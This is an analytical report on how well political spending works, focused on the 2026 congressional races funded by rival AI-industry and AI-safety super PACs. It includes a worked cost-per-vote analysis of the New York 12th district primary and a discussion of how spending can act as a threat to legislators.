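Estimating β is difficult because appealing candidates attract both votes and money. Cox therefore uses changes in a group's budget that are unrelated to the race. Suppose a super PAC active in an Ohio district gets most of its money from donors in Texas. If incomes fall in those donors' neighbourhoods, the super PAC will have less to spend in Ohio, but Ohio voters' opinion of the candidate won't change. A fall in the candidate's vote would then reflect the missing money. Cox measures these donor shocks with tax data by zip code, leaving out donors from the state holding the election. He also uses the range of donors' political views, because a group whose donors agree can raise money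 more easily.

This method is much weaker for primaries, where groups have fewer donors and many spend nothing. Cox therefore estimates the main primary results without donor shocks and relies on the other factors to account for differences between candidates. He reports largely similar results when he uses the shocks. Still, the primary estimates are more likely to reflect a candidate's appeal as well as the effect of money.

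| Election | β for the candidate's campaign (95% interval) | β for super PACs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.0445 (0.0117 to 0.0773) | 0.0153 (0.0048 to 0.0259) |
| Republican primary | 0.0272 (0.0177 to 0.0368) | 0.0208 (0.0069 to 0.0347) |
| Democratic primary | 0.0415 (0.0288 to 0.0542) | 0.0043 (−0.0057 to 0.0143) |

At equal levels of spending, a super PAC had about a third of the effect of a campaign in general elections, three quarters in Republican primaries and a tenth in Democratic ones. Cox suggests that campaign spending has more effect because candidates' ads are more likely to stay on message and less likely to be negative, and because campaigns pay lower rates for airtime. He thinks super PACs did better in Republican primaries partly because of organised efforts by donors such as the Koch brothers. However, the intervals for the two parties overlap, so the gap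 may be smaller than estimated. Party committees and traditional PACs had no measurable effect in either party's primaries.

### Why the two sides' money largely cancels

Cox then uses the model to estimate what would have happened without super PACs. In races with an incumbent, the average Republican's share of the general-election vote would have been 2.2% lower, so a candidate with 50% of the vote would have received about 48.9%. The interval for this estimate just includes zero. Republicans would have lost six or seven House seats per election, out of about 325 in the analysis.

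The effect is small because both parties have super PACs and each side's spending offsets much of the other's. Other groups and candidates would also have replaced some of the lost money, increasing their own general-election spending by 8.5%. When Cox leaves out these reactions by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, the estimated effect is 92% smaller on average, and super PACs wrongly appear to have slightly helped Democrats.

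Super PACs affect primaries more in some respects. Without them, total spending would have been 11% lower in primaries with an incumbent and 23% lower in primaries for open seats. Republican incumbents facing a challenger would have received a 3.2% larger share of the primary vote, although the interval for this estimate also includes zero. Democratic incumbents would have gained 0.3%. The effect is more concentrated than these averages suggest, because super PACs spent money in only one in five contested primaries.

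Donors on each side have reason to keep spending even when the combined effect is small, because their side would lose votes if it stopped alone. Cox tests this by modeling a ban on one side's super PACs. If only Republicans lost theirs, their share of the general-election vote would fall by about one percentage point more than under a ban on both sides.

Cox's experiment sets one party against the other in a general election, but two AI groups may back rival candidates in the same primary, where their money may cancel in a similar way. When only one AI group enters, opposing spending isn't guaranteed, since super PACs were the only outside groups spending in 43% of the primaries that drew outside money. A super PAC that faces no opposing spending may therefore get more for its money than Cox's averages suggest.

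Cox's results are also limited by data that end in 2018, before AI companies and their critics began spending on elections. The data leave out nonprofits that do not report their donors. They also leave out California after 2012, because candidates from all parties there compete in a single primary.

*Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending* (Kenkel and Meisels, 2023) reviews other research on congressional races, which also finds that outside money has limited effects. Studies of state elections give mixed results but generally find stronger effects. One reason, which Cox mentions, is that state candidates raise much less money, so an outside group can outspend them more easily. For a group that wants to influence state AI laws, the larger effects in state legislative races may matter more than the small ones in congressional races.

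### Why later dollars buy less

Cox's formula uses square roots, so it assumes diminishing returns, like those of the invented campaign in the first section. The first $1 million has the same effect as the next $3 million, or the $5 million after that.

Kenkel and Meisels use a logarithm instead, so when spending is high, each doubling adds about the same amount of effect. Cox's formula takes the square root of each group's spending separately, so two super PACs that spend $5 million each have about 41% more effect than one that spends $10 million. Kenkel and Meisels add up the spending before taking the logarithm, so splitting the money between equally effective groups gains nothing.

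The researchers chose the shapes of both formulas in advance, so neither proves that returns diminish. The television data are evidence against diminishing returns, since vote share rose fairly steadily with a candidate's advertising lead. The gains seemed to shrink only at very high volumes, and even there more ads almost always added some votes. However, the two sides in those races usually matched each other's ads, so very large leads were rare. The evidence therefore largely excludes primaries in which one side spends ten times as much as the other.

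Cox's estimates also show that a campaign's next dollar does not always add more than a super PAC's, because a dollar adds less the more its spender has already spent. In Republican primaries, the two dollars add the same amount when the campaign has spent 1.7 times as much as the super PAC. In Democratic primaries, that happens only when the campaign has spent about 93 times as much, so the campaign's next dollar almost always adds more.

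### Carrick Flynn's race in Oregon

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had worked on pandemic and AI policy, ran for the Democratic nomination in a new House district in Oregon. Outside groups spent $12.3 million to support him, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was his largest backer. Groups supporting Andrea Salinas, a state representative, spent $1.7 million. Salinas won with about twice as many votes as Flynn.

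Spread over the 52,000 or so voters in that year's median contested Democratic House primary, Flynn's outside money would have come to $237 each.

By mid-April, Flynn's own campaign had raised 60% more than Salinas's from donors whose gifts were large enough to itemise, but only 2.5% of that money came from Oregon, compared with 80% of hers. In Bonica's data, a candidate with about 90% of the money in a contested primary wins roughly 85% of the time. Flynn had about 88% of the two candidates' outside money and still lost. Bonica's pattern describes money that candidates raise themselves, which reflects their support as well as paying for ads. Money from one wealthy backer also pays for ads, but it isn't evidence of wider support.

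Under Cox's estimates for Democratic primaries, if a single super PAC had spent the whole $12.3 million, it would have had the same effect as about $132,000 spent by the candidate's campaign. Even at the top of Cox's interval for super PACs, the equivalent is about $1.5 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply the formula to far more money than super PACs usually spent in primaries.

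Although Flynn lost, the ads may have won him thousands of votes, since he started out almost unknown and finished second in a crowded field. The donors could not have known in advance whether the last few million dollars would win him more. A smaller sum, spent earlier and raised from more people, might have done as much.

### Why win rates mislead

Political groups often advertise the share of their candidates who won, but a high share doesn't show that their spending changed the results. In House elections the candidate who spends more wins over 90% of the time, according to the Center for Responsive Politics figure in LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*. Much of that correlation would exist even if spending had no effect, because donors prefer likely winners and popular candidates raise money more easily.

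Candidates who pay for their own campaigns can spend heavily without being popular, so their results help separate the effect of money from that of popularity. In 2008 about 50 congressional candidates each put more than $500,000 of their own money into their campaigns, and only 11 won. This may understate the effect of money, since some of them were probably weak candidates or faced strong incumbents.

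A super PAC's win rate can be a misleading measure of its influence. In a hypothetical case, one super PAC supports 20 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning without its help. Even if its ads persuade nobody, it can expect 18 victories, a 90% win rate. Another supports ten candidates and raises each one's chance from 40% to 50%. It can expect five victories, a 50% win rate, but that is one more than it could expect without its spending.

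Groups can easily pick candidates who are likely to win, since many House members face no serious opponent in the primary or the general election. They may still have reasons to support these candidates, such as gaining access to the winner. Kenkel and Meisels find signs that access partly motivates outside spending by traditional PACs and nonprofits, but not by super PACs. A long record of wins may also make other legislators more cautious about opposing the group.

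Judging a group's effect requires comparing the result of each race with the candidate's chances before the group began spending. Polls and betting markets can give a rough estimate of those chances in the most closely watched races, such as the 2026 primary in New York's 12th district.

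## A worked example: New York's 12th congressional district, 2026

Both AI camps spent heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. An industry advocate told Rogelberg that it was the only race up to that point in which they had fought each other directly. Eight months before the vote, a supporter of one candidate published an estimate of how much a donation would raise that candidate's chance of winning, so the race offers a rare chance to compare such an estimate with what happened.

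### The seat and the candidates

The district runs through Manhattan from about 17th Street to 100th Street. Its Democratic congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, which left a safe seat open.

Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly and a former software engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act. He made AI central to his campaign, and his platform covered children's online safety, deepfakes, data centres and jobs, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Micah Lasher, also an Assembly member, had worked for Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. All three endorsed him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, and George Conway, a lawyer turned activist.

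Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026. He led Bores by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted that night, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). He takes office in January 2027.

### Neyman's estimate of what a donation would do

Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, published his estimate on 20 October 2025, the day Bores entered the race. He was not neutral, since he was urging readers to donate and planned to give the legal maximum himself. But he set out his steps in enough detail for others to check. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning.

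An extra donation changes the result only if Bores would otherwise have lost narrowly. Neyman therefore worked out how likely Bores was to lose by fewer than 1,000 votes and what it would cost to win 1,000 more.

Neyman guessed average vote shares of 35% for Lasher, 25% for Bores and 15% for Erik Bottcher, a city council member then in the race, with the other 25% scattered. He then simulated elections by drawing shares around those averages from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 100%. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of the simulations. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, in line with the district's recent primaries, so 1,000 votes was about 1.1 points, and the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes was about 1.6%.

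A cruder calculation gives a similar answer without any simulation. Suppose the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so that the chance of a margin below one point is 1/30. With three serious candidates, Bores has a 2/3 chance of being one of the top two. If he is, he is as likely to be just behind as just ahead. The chance that he loses by less than a point is then:

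**1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%**

One point is 900 votes, so the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 is about 1.2%.

To price a vote, Neyman started from $100, a rule of thumb for primaries that get little media attention. He admitted that he had no good source for it beyond figures that experts mention casually and his own intuition. He then tripled it. The district is one of the richest in the country, so he expected heavy fundraising and diminishing returns. Advertising in New York is also unusually expensive. The resulting $300 is near the top of the $50 to $365 range in the published studies. It gives:

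**$300 × 1,000 votes ÷ 1.6 points = $187,500 per point**

Neyman rounded this to $190,000 per percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning. With the cruder 1.2%, the figure would be about $243,000.

These figures leave out the endorsements that early money can attract and the rivals it can deter. Political operatives had told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He took the low end, since operatives have a motive to make donating seem urgent, and counted each dollar given in 2025 as two given in 2026. For launch day he used a multiplier of 2.5, because campaigns often announce their first-day total. Bottcher had raised $683,000 on his first day.

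Neyman then allowed for the possibility that donations to Bores would provoke opposition. He assumed that a technology-funded super PAC had an 80% chance of entering the race whatever Bores raised. If Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day, he thought, the super PAC would spend about $300,000 more in that case, and there was a further 5% chance that it would enter only because of the extra money and spend about $2 million. He counted super PAC money as a quarter as effective as early donations to the campaign. The expected harm is then:

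**(0.80 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000) ÷ 4 = $85,000**

That is 8.5% of the extra $1 million, which he rounded up to 10%.

| Cost of one point of win probability | Given on launch day | Given later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising effect only | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| After counting the value of early money | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| After the 10% discount for provoked opposition | $85,000 | $105,000 |

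Neyman put the middle half of his uncertainty about the launch-day figure between $40,000 and $170,000.

Early donors also benefited from the separate $3,500 limits for the primary and the general election. The campaign could not spend a general-election gift before the primary, but the gift still counted in the fundraising totals that impress endorsers, and donors would get it back if Bores lost the primary. On Neyman's figures, at least half of an early dollar's value came from impressing endorsers, and the chance of a refund was 80%. The second $3,500 therefore had at least half the effect of the first for a fifth of the expected cost.

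### Dickens's replication

Michael Dickens, who researches where donations do the most good, rebuilt the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain inputs. He accepted the model's structure and most of its numbers. His main criticism was that Neyman had entered a single number for each input, so he replaced most of these numbers with ranges based on his own judgment.

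For money given in 2025 after launch day, Dickens found a 50% interval of $36,000 to $380,000 per point, so the top was about eleven times the bottom. Neyman's comparable range, which Dickens inferred from the launch-day range, was $49,000 to $210,000, a ratio of a little over four.

The cost of a vote accounts for most of the extra width. Dickens thought $300 was a reasonable central guess, but his upper estimate was ten times his lower one. The formula multiplies by this cost, so any error in it changes the answer by the same proportion. Before any allowance for early money, $100 a vote would give $62,500 per point and $1,000 a vote would give $625,000.

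The next most important inputs were the value of early money and the discount for provoked opposition, both of which Dickens called made up. He suspected that the 10% discount was too low but kept it as his central value because he had no evidence for a better number. He also noticed that turnout in the district was less certain than the 90,000 figure suggested. About 90,000 people voted in each primary from 2020 to 2024, but only 45,000 did in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016.

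Dickens's range reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about its design. Both versions assume, for instance, that the thousandth extra vote costs the same as the first. That assumption hardly matters for a donor giving a few thousand dollars, but it would matter a great deal to a super PAC deciding whether to spend $5 million.

### The April 2026 revision

By April, Neyman estimated in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that $3,500 would bring Bores about five votes, or $700 per vote. His October figures had implied about twelve votes for the same amount. He also estimated that $3,500 would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, or slightly less than $350,000 per point.

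His explanation of the changes allows a closer figure. The race had stayed tight, which made a result within 1,000 votes about 1.5 times as likely as he had thought. But Bores and the outside groups had raised or spent more than he expected, and he had become slightly more sceptical about campaign spending in general. Together these cut the effect of a dollar by a factor of about 2.5. Applied to the original advertising cost, the two changes give:

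**$190,000 × 2.5 ÷ 1.5 = about $317,000 per point**

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's chance of winning | 20% | 30% |
| Votes gained per $3,500 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Cost of a vote | $300 | $700 |
| Cost of one point of win probability | $85,000 to $105,000 | about $317,000 |

Most of the increase in the last row came from the loss of the early-money advantage, which Neyman had predicted. No more fundraising reports were due before the primary, so a late donation could buy advertising but could not attract endorsements by improving the next report. Removing the early-money adjustment raised the cost by about two thirds, from $190,000 to $317,000.

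Like Kenkel and Meisels's formula, Neyman's revision treats spending by friendly super PACs as reducing the value of a donation to the campaign. Under Cox's formula, that spending would not reduce the donation's value, and part of the 2.5 would be too pessimistic.

Neyman also compared donating with volunteering. He guessed that volunteers would win one vote for every five to ten hours they spent phoning or canvassing strangers, and that they might win one an hour by talking to people they already know. At $700 a vote, an hour spent talking to acquaintances would be worth as much to the campaign as a $700 donation.

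### Who spent what

The candidates' own campaigns raised fairly similar amounts. By the end of March, Conway had raised $3.2 million, Bores $2.9 million, Schlossberg $2.3 million and Lasher $2.1 million, according to The Candidate's *2026 NY-12 U.S. House Race*. The outside groups spent several times as much.

Leading the Future, the industry-funded network, attacked Bores through an affiliate called Think Big. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* quotes a spokesperson saying that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, but the filings show that Leading the Future spent first. It had spent $1.1 million against Bores by mid-February, when Public First Action's Democratic arm was putting in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

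That arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, became the largest spender on Bores's side. In the second quarter of 2026 it received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First PAC (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Much of Public First PAC's money that quarter came from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

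Other donors joined in for their own reasons. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) traced the money group by group:

| Group | Position | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | against Bores | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | for Bores | Public First |
| You Can Push Back | for Bores | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire ($3.5 million) |
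| Dream NYC | for Bores | mostly an Anthropic employee (nearly $300,000) |
| Nuestro PAC | against Lasher (over $3 million spent) | other committees, including Somos PAC |
| Stand for New York | for Lasher | Michael Bloomberg ($10 million) |

Nuestro PAC presents itself as a group for Latino interests. City & State suggested that its attacks might be part of the AI fight, because Somos PAC had recently received a large donation from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The donation is, at most, weak evidence of a connection.

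The published totals differ mainly because they include different groups. The earliest total below, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, also counts spending only up to about three weeks before the vote.

| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC; Think Big |
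| NOTUS, after the vote | about $13 million | about $8 million | Public First's network; Leading the Future |
| Rogelberg, after the vote | $19 million | $8 million | the pro-safety super PACs together; Leading the Future |
| Leading the Future's statement | $21 million | not given | five super PACs that it ties to Anthropic and its allies |

NPR (via WYSU, 2026) put the total for both sides at more than $23 million, counting groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic.

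Larsen's $3.5 million and Dream NYC's spending of at least $580,000 explain most of the gap between $13 million and $19 million, bringing the NOTUS figure to about $17 million. Adding Nuestro PAC's spending against Lasher would bring it to roughly $20 million, close to the total Leading the Future gave for its opponents' spending.

These totals leave out the $10 million Bloomberg spent supporting his former aide, Lasher, for reasons that had little to do with AI, so they make the race look much more lopsided than it was. With that money included, outside groups spent about $18 million on advertising that helped Lasher, directly or by attacking his closest rival, and between $19 million and $22 million helping Bores, depending on whether Rogelberg's total already includes Nuestro PAC. In an April update, Neyman had expected $5 million from Bloomberg, half the actual amount.

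Employees on both sides of the AI industry's divide also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Transformer had counted $186,000 from people at Anthropic, $73,800 from Google and $57,500 from OpenAI, whose co-founder Greg Brockman was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

### What the result says about the estimate

Bores's defeat is weak evidence against Neyman's forecast, which gave him a 30% chance of winning and so a 70% chance of losing. Suppose a sceptic had given him a 5% chance of winning. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now put about 58% on the sceptic's, because the defeat had a 95% probability under that forecast and a 70% probability under Neyman's.

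The cost per point is even harder to check, because it depends on what would have happened with slightly more or less money. An extra donation of a few thousand dollars would not have changed the result, since a four-point lead among 90,000 voters is 3,600 votes, and more with higher turnout. But Neyman's estimate already assumed that a donation would almost certainly make no difference. In his October model, even an extra $300,000 would have decided the race less than 2% of the time.

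The margin is evidence about one input, the chance of a close finish. The crude model gave only a 13% chance that first and second place would finish within four points of each other. The race was closer than expected under that model, which fits Neyman's decision in April to treat a narrow finish as more likely. Bores also did better than the 25% average share Neyman had guessed for him in October.

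The price of $700 a vote is hard to apply to super PACs. At that price, $19 million would have bought about 27,000 votes, most of the 31,500 Bores would have received with 35% of 90,000 votes. The outside groups probably didn't persuade nearly all of his voters, since many would have supported a sitting Assembly member anyway. Either the groups paid far more than $700 for each extra vote or the opposing advertising cancelled much of what they bought. Neyman's figure was for a small donation to the candidate's own campaign, and Cox's estimates for Democratic primaries also suggest that super PACs get much less for their money.

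The polls also didn't give a reliable baseline for measuring the effect of the money. In March, a Public First Action poll put Bores first with 20%, a point ahead of Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A Leading the Future poll put Schlossberg first with 23%, Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%. Both groups wanted to show that their advertising was working. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead, and they proved more accurate.

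The attacks may even have helped Bores. Neyman believed that Leading the Future's advertising had raised his chances, because national newspapers and podcasts covered him as the candidate whom AI billionaires wanted to stop. NPR found that the many advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. The evidence is thin, since Bores might have risen without the attacks, and nobody randomly assigned neighbourhoods to receive them, as Gerber did with his mailings. Even if the attacks did help him, the industry side may have cared more about warning other legislators than about this race.

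Neyman's discount for provoked opposition accounted for donations to Bores drawing in more industry money, but not for industry money drawing in donors for Bores, which also happened. Larsen told the New York Times that Think Big's attacks disgusted him and that he wanted to be a counterweight. A better model would include both responses and estimate, for a donor on either side, how much of each dollar the other side will match.

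### What electing Bores would have changed

Neyman's and Dickens's figures cover only the chance of winning. A win is worth the difference between what the candidate would do in office and what the likely alternative would do. In this race, the likely alternative agreed with Bores on much of the AI agenda.

Lasher and Bores had similar records on AI regulation, the issue that mattered most to the people paying for the advertisements. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453*. After winning, he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores and said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies, Rogelberg reported.

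Bores and Micah Lasher differed most clearly in their priorities. Bores made AI arguably his main issue. The Lasher campaign's *Platform and Policies*, as it stood in April, had sections on affordability, health care, public safety, schools, climate and foreign policy, but none on AI. Neyman based his case for Bores on this difference. He thought Bores might be the only member of Congress to put AI safety first, and that other House Democrats would treat him as their expert on it.

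Members of Congress vote on thousands of questions but can push hard on only a few. A member who only votes for a clause adds one vote, which matters only if the count is close. A member who makes the clause a priority can also draft it, find co-sponsors and insist on keeping it when party leaders are choosing what to drop from a larger bill. How much that is worth depends on how much of it a first-term member can achieve.

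An invented example shows how sharply the cost depends on the alternative. Suppose that electing Bores would raise a provision's chance of passing by 2 percentage points compared with electing someone who ignored AI, and that each point of win probability costs $317,000, the April figure. The cost per point for the provision then depends on what his rival would do:

| Rival's own contribution to the provision's chance | Bores's advantage | Cost per point for the provision |
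|---|---|---|
| none | 2 points | about $16 million |
| 1 point | 1 point | about $32 million |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 points | about $63 million |
| 2 points | none | no amount of spending helps |

Each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning raises the provision's chances by a hundredth of Bores's advantage. Halving that advantage therefore doubles the cost of a given gain, even if the price of a vote doesn't change.

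A donor has to compare Bores with whoever would win in his place, before knowing who that would be. In April, Neyman put the chances of winning at 55% for Lasher, 30% for Bores and 15% for Schlossberg. Lasher therefore had about a 79% chance of winning if Bores lost, and the right comparison was an average of the two rivals weighted by their chances. The weights also depend on which voters the money reaches, because an advertisement that wins over Schlossberg's supporters can still decide a contest between Bores and Lasher.

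Spending on Bores could have been counterproductive for donors who wanted a ban on frontier AI development. One reader of Neyman's October post worried that Bores, who described AI safety as good for innovation, would resist such a ban more firmly than an average Democrat would.

Leading the Future, on the other side, faced the same problem. Its $8 million helped defeat Bores, the sponsor of a law it disliked, but the seat went to Lasher, one of the law's co-sponsors. If Lasher fights for AI rules less than Bores would have, the industry side gained something, but far less than if an opponent of state regulation had won. Groups can easily miss this if they look only at the candidate they support or attack when choosing races. A much less publicised primary between a supporter and an opponent of preemption might offer either camp more for the same money, even if a point of win probability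 cost twice as much there.

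## Spending meant to warn legislators

Leading the Future, the industry-funded network, spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who lost. Other legislators who saw the attacks may have decided to leave AI alone. That would be a threat effect, in which legislators change their behaviour because they fear that a group will spend against them. A group can have this effect without changing any election result, and sometimes without spending anything.

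### How a threat can replace spending

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, tried to explain why interest groups give so little. In 1998 the federal sugar programme was worth more than $1 billion to American producers, by a government estimate, but the industry gave only $2.8 million in political contributions over that two-year election cycle. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, describe one explanation, that contributors get little leverage because a single gift is only loosely connected to election results or a legislator's decisions. Chamon and Kaplan proposed another explanation, that groups may get much of their influence from money they could give to a legislator's opponent but don't.

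Their model has two candidates and one interest group, which wants a policy that voters dislike. The candidates care only about winning. The group moves first and offers each candidate a deal that depends on what both of them do, so it can promise money for support and also promise to fund the opponent of anyone who refuses. The candidates then decide how strongly to back the policy. In the simplest version, candidate 1 wins if

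**b + ε − τ₁ + τ₂ + m₁ − m₂ > 0**

where b is her advantage with voters before the campaign, ε is chance, τ is how strongly each candidate backs the group's policy, and m is the money the group gives each of them. One unit of support for the policy costs a candidate as many votes as one unit of money wins.

Suppose the group can give a candidate at most M. If candidate 1 refuses to back the policy, the group gives M to candidate 2. Backing the policy at level M would lose candidate 1 exactly as many votes as that gift would, so she has no reason to refuse. Candidate 2 faces the same threat. In a close race, both candidates therefore back the policy at level M and the group spends nothing.

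When one candidate is very likely to win, the group does better by concentrating on her. It gives her M if she agrees to back its policy and gives her opponent M if she refuses. The difference between the two outcomes is 2M, so she backs the policy at level 2M, twice what the group spends.

In an example from Chamon and Kaplan, a group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to help. She provides as much support as a $12,000 gift would buy without a threat. The weaker candidate knows that if he refuses, the gift to his rival will rise from $2,000 to $10,000, so he provides $8,000 worth of support. The group gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000, so its contributions reflect only a tenth of its influence.

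Threats are also cheap because a group can make the same one to every candidate. Eleven sugar industry PACs each had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could give one candidate for the primary and general election together. If all eleven had threatened to fund the opponents of unhelpful candidates, every House winner would have faced a possible $110,000 in contributions to an opponent. Across 435 seats, the threats would have totaled about $48 million, 40 times what the industry's PACs gave to House candidates. Contribution limits reduce the size of these threats, but super PACs can spend without limit, so they can threaten much more.

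The model's predictions fit House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave substantial sums to both parties almost never funded both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. PACs that favoured one party gave mainly in close races. This pattern does not show that threats changed any legislator's vote, since a group that only wanted access to whoever held office would also give to sure winners, and Chamon and Kaplan's direct evidence of threats is anecdotal.

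Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. A threat costs nothing in the model because every candidate believes it and none defies it. In practice some legislators will refuse, and the group has to punish a few of them to stay credible, which uses up its reserve. A group with $20 million can threaten each of 40 legislators with $20 million, but if all 40 refuse, it has only $500,000 for each. The model also has only one group, so nobody defends the legislators it attacks.

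A group that openly traded money for a vote would be committing bribery, but it can legally announce what kind of politician it will oppose and then spend against one as a warning to the others.

### Fairshake and the crypto votes

The AI networks had a recent example to copy in Fairshake, a super PAC financed by cryptocurrency companies and investors, with one affiliate for each party. Leading the Future copied that structure and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in technology critic Molly White's spending tracker. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, put crypto groups' spending in the 2024 elections at $130 million.

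Fairshake's largest target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted the crypto industry. The network spent about $40 million to defeat him. It also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running in California's Senate primary. Both candidates lost. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, which helps fund Fairshake, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

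Congress then gave the industry much of what it wanted. In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The Senate had passed it 68 to 30. The House also passed the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on crypto markets, 294 to 134.

The timing fits a threat effect, but the 2024 election also gave Republicans the Senate and returned a president who had courted the industry to the White House. Many House Democrats had supported crypto bills before Brown lost. In May 2024, 71 voted for a predecessor of the CLARITY Act, and 78 voted for the CLARITY Act 14 months later. If Brown's defeat had frightened many House Democrats, the increase would probably have been larger than seven. The comparison is rough because the bills differed, some members had been replaced, and Fairshake had attacked Porter before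 the first vote.

It is also unclear whether the money caused Brown's defeat. He lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by about 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate. But for the spending to work as a warning, other legislators only had to believe that Fairshake had made the difference. A better test of the warning's effect would compare senators who faced re-election in 2026 with those who did not face it until 2030. If senators feared Fairshake, the first group should have moved further towards the industry.

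In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although crypto groups had spent more than $64 million to oppose him and support the Republican, Jon Husted, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake, whose leverage depends on that fear. That is probably right about large general-election campaigns, though 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. A legislator might still prefer not to go through what Brown did. The crypto groups also have money left, having spent a little over $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

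Most of their other spending looked more like the gifts to sure winners in the model. Crypto groups spent money on 100 seats in 2026, and the amounts for 26 of them were almost identical, at about $150,000 each. Such gifts also raise a group's win rate, which is a poor measure of its influence but makes its threats more convincing.

### The two AI networks

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network that would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the AI industry back. Public First started months later to counter it.

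| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws | stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without adequate federal rules |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million to the nonprofit); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million to the super PAC) |
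| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Anthropic restricted its gift to policy education, so the gift doesn't pay for campaign advertisements directly, but it may help to pay for them indirectly. A nonprofit that covers its educational work with a restricted gift can spend more of its other money on elections. The gift may have made it easier for Public First Action to transfer nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Axios found that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave the network's main super PAC a total of more than $2 million.

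A group that wants to deter legislators has reason to advertise a large reserve. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs' federal filings show $80.8 million for the whole cycle. The announced total may have included money for the nonprofit arm, which does not disclose its donors, and pledges that were never paid. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a commentary critical of the network, Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

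Several smaller groups also spent money. Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back and the Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers and activists support, want stronger AI rules. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran advertisements that promoted AI and warned against left-wing plans to regulate it.

### What the money did in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). They had spent $55.5 million by mid-August (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), so about $23.5 million came in roughly the last eleven weeks.

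The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future's filings show $37.6 million in total spending across 50 races, of which roughly $10 million was for the general election. That puts its primary spending at roughly $28 million and Public First's at something like $23 million, so the two sides were fairly evenly matched in the primaries.

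Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. By Chamon and Kaplan's rule, that makes it a special interest rather than a partisan group, because neither party received more than three quarters of its support. It also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, as their model predicts for such groups. But all of its spending against candidates targeted one Democrat, Bores, so Republican legislators had no example of the network punishing a member of their party.

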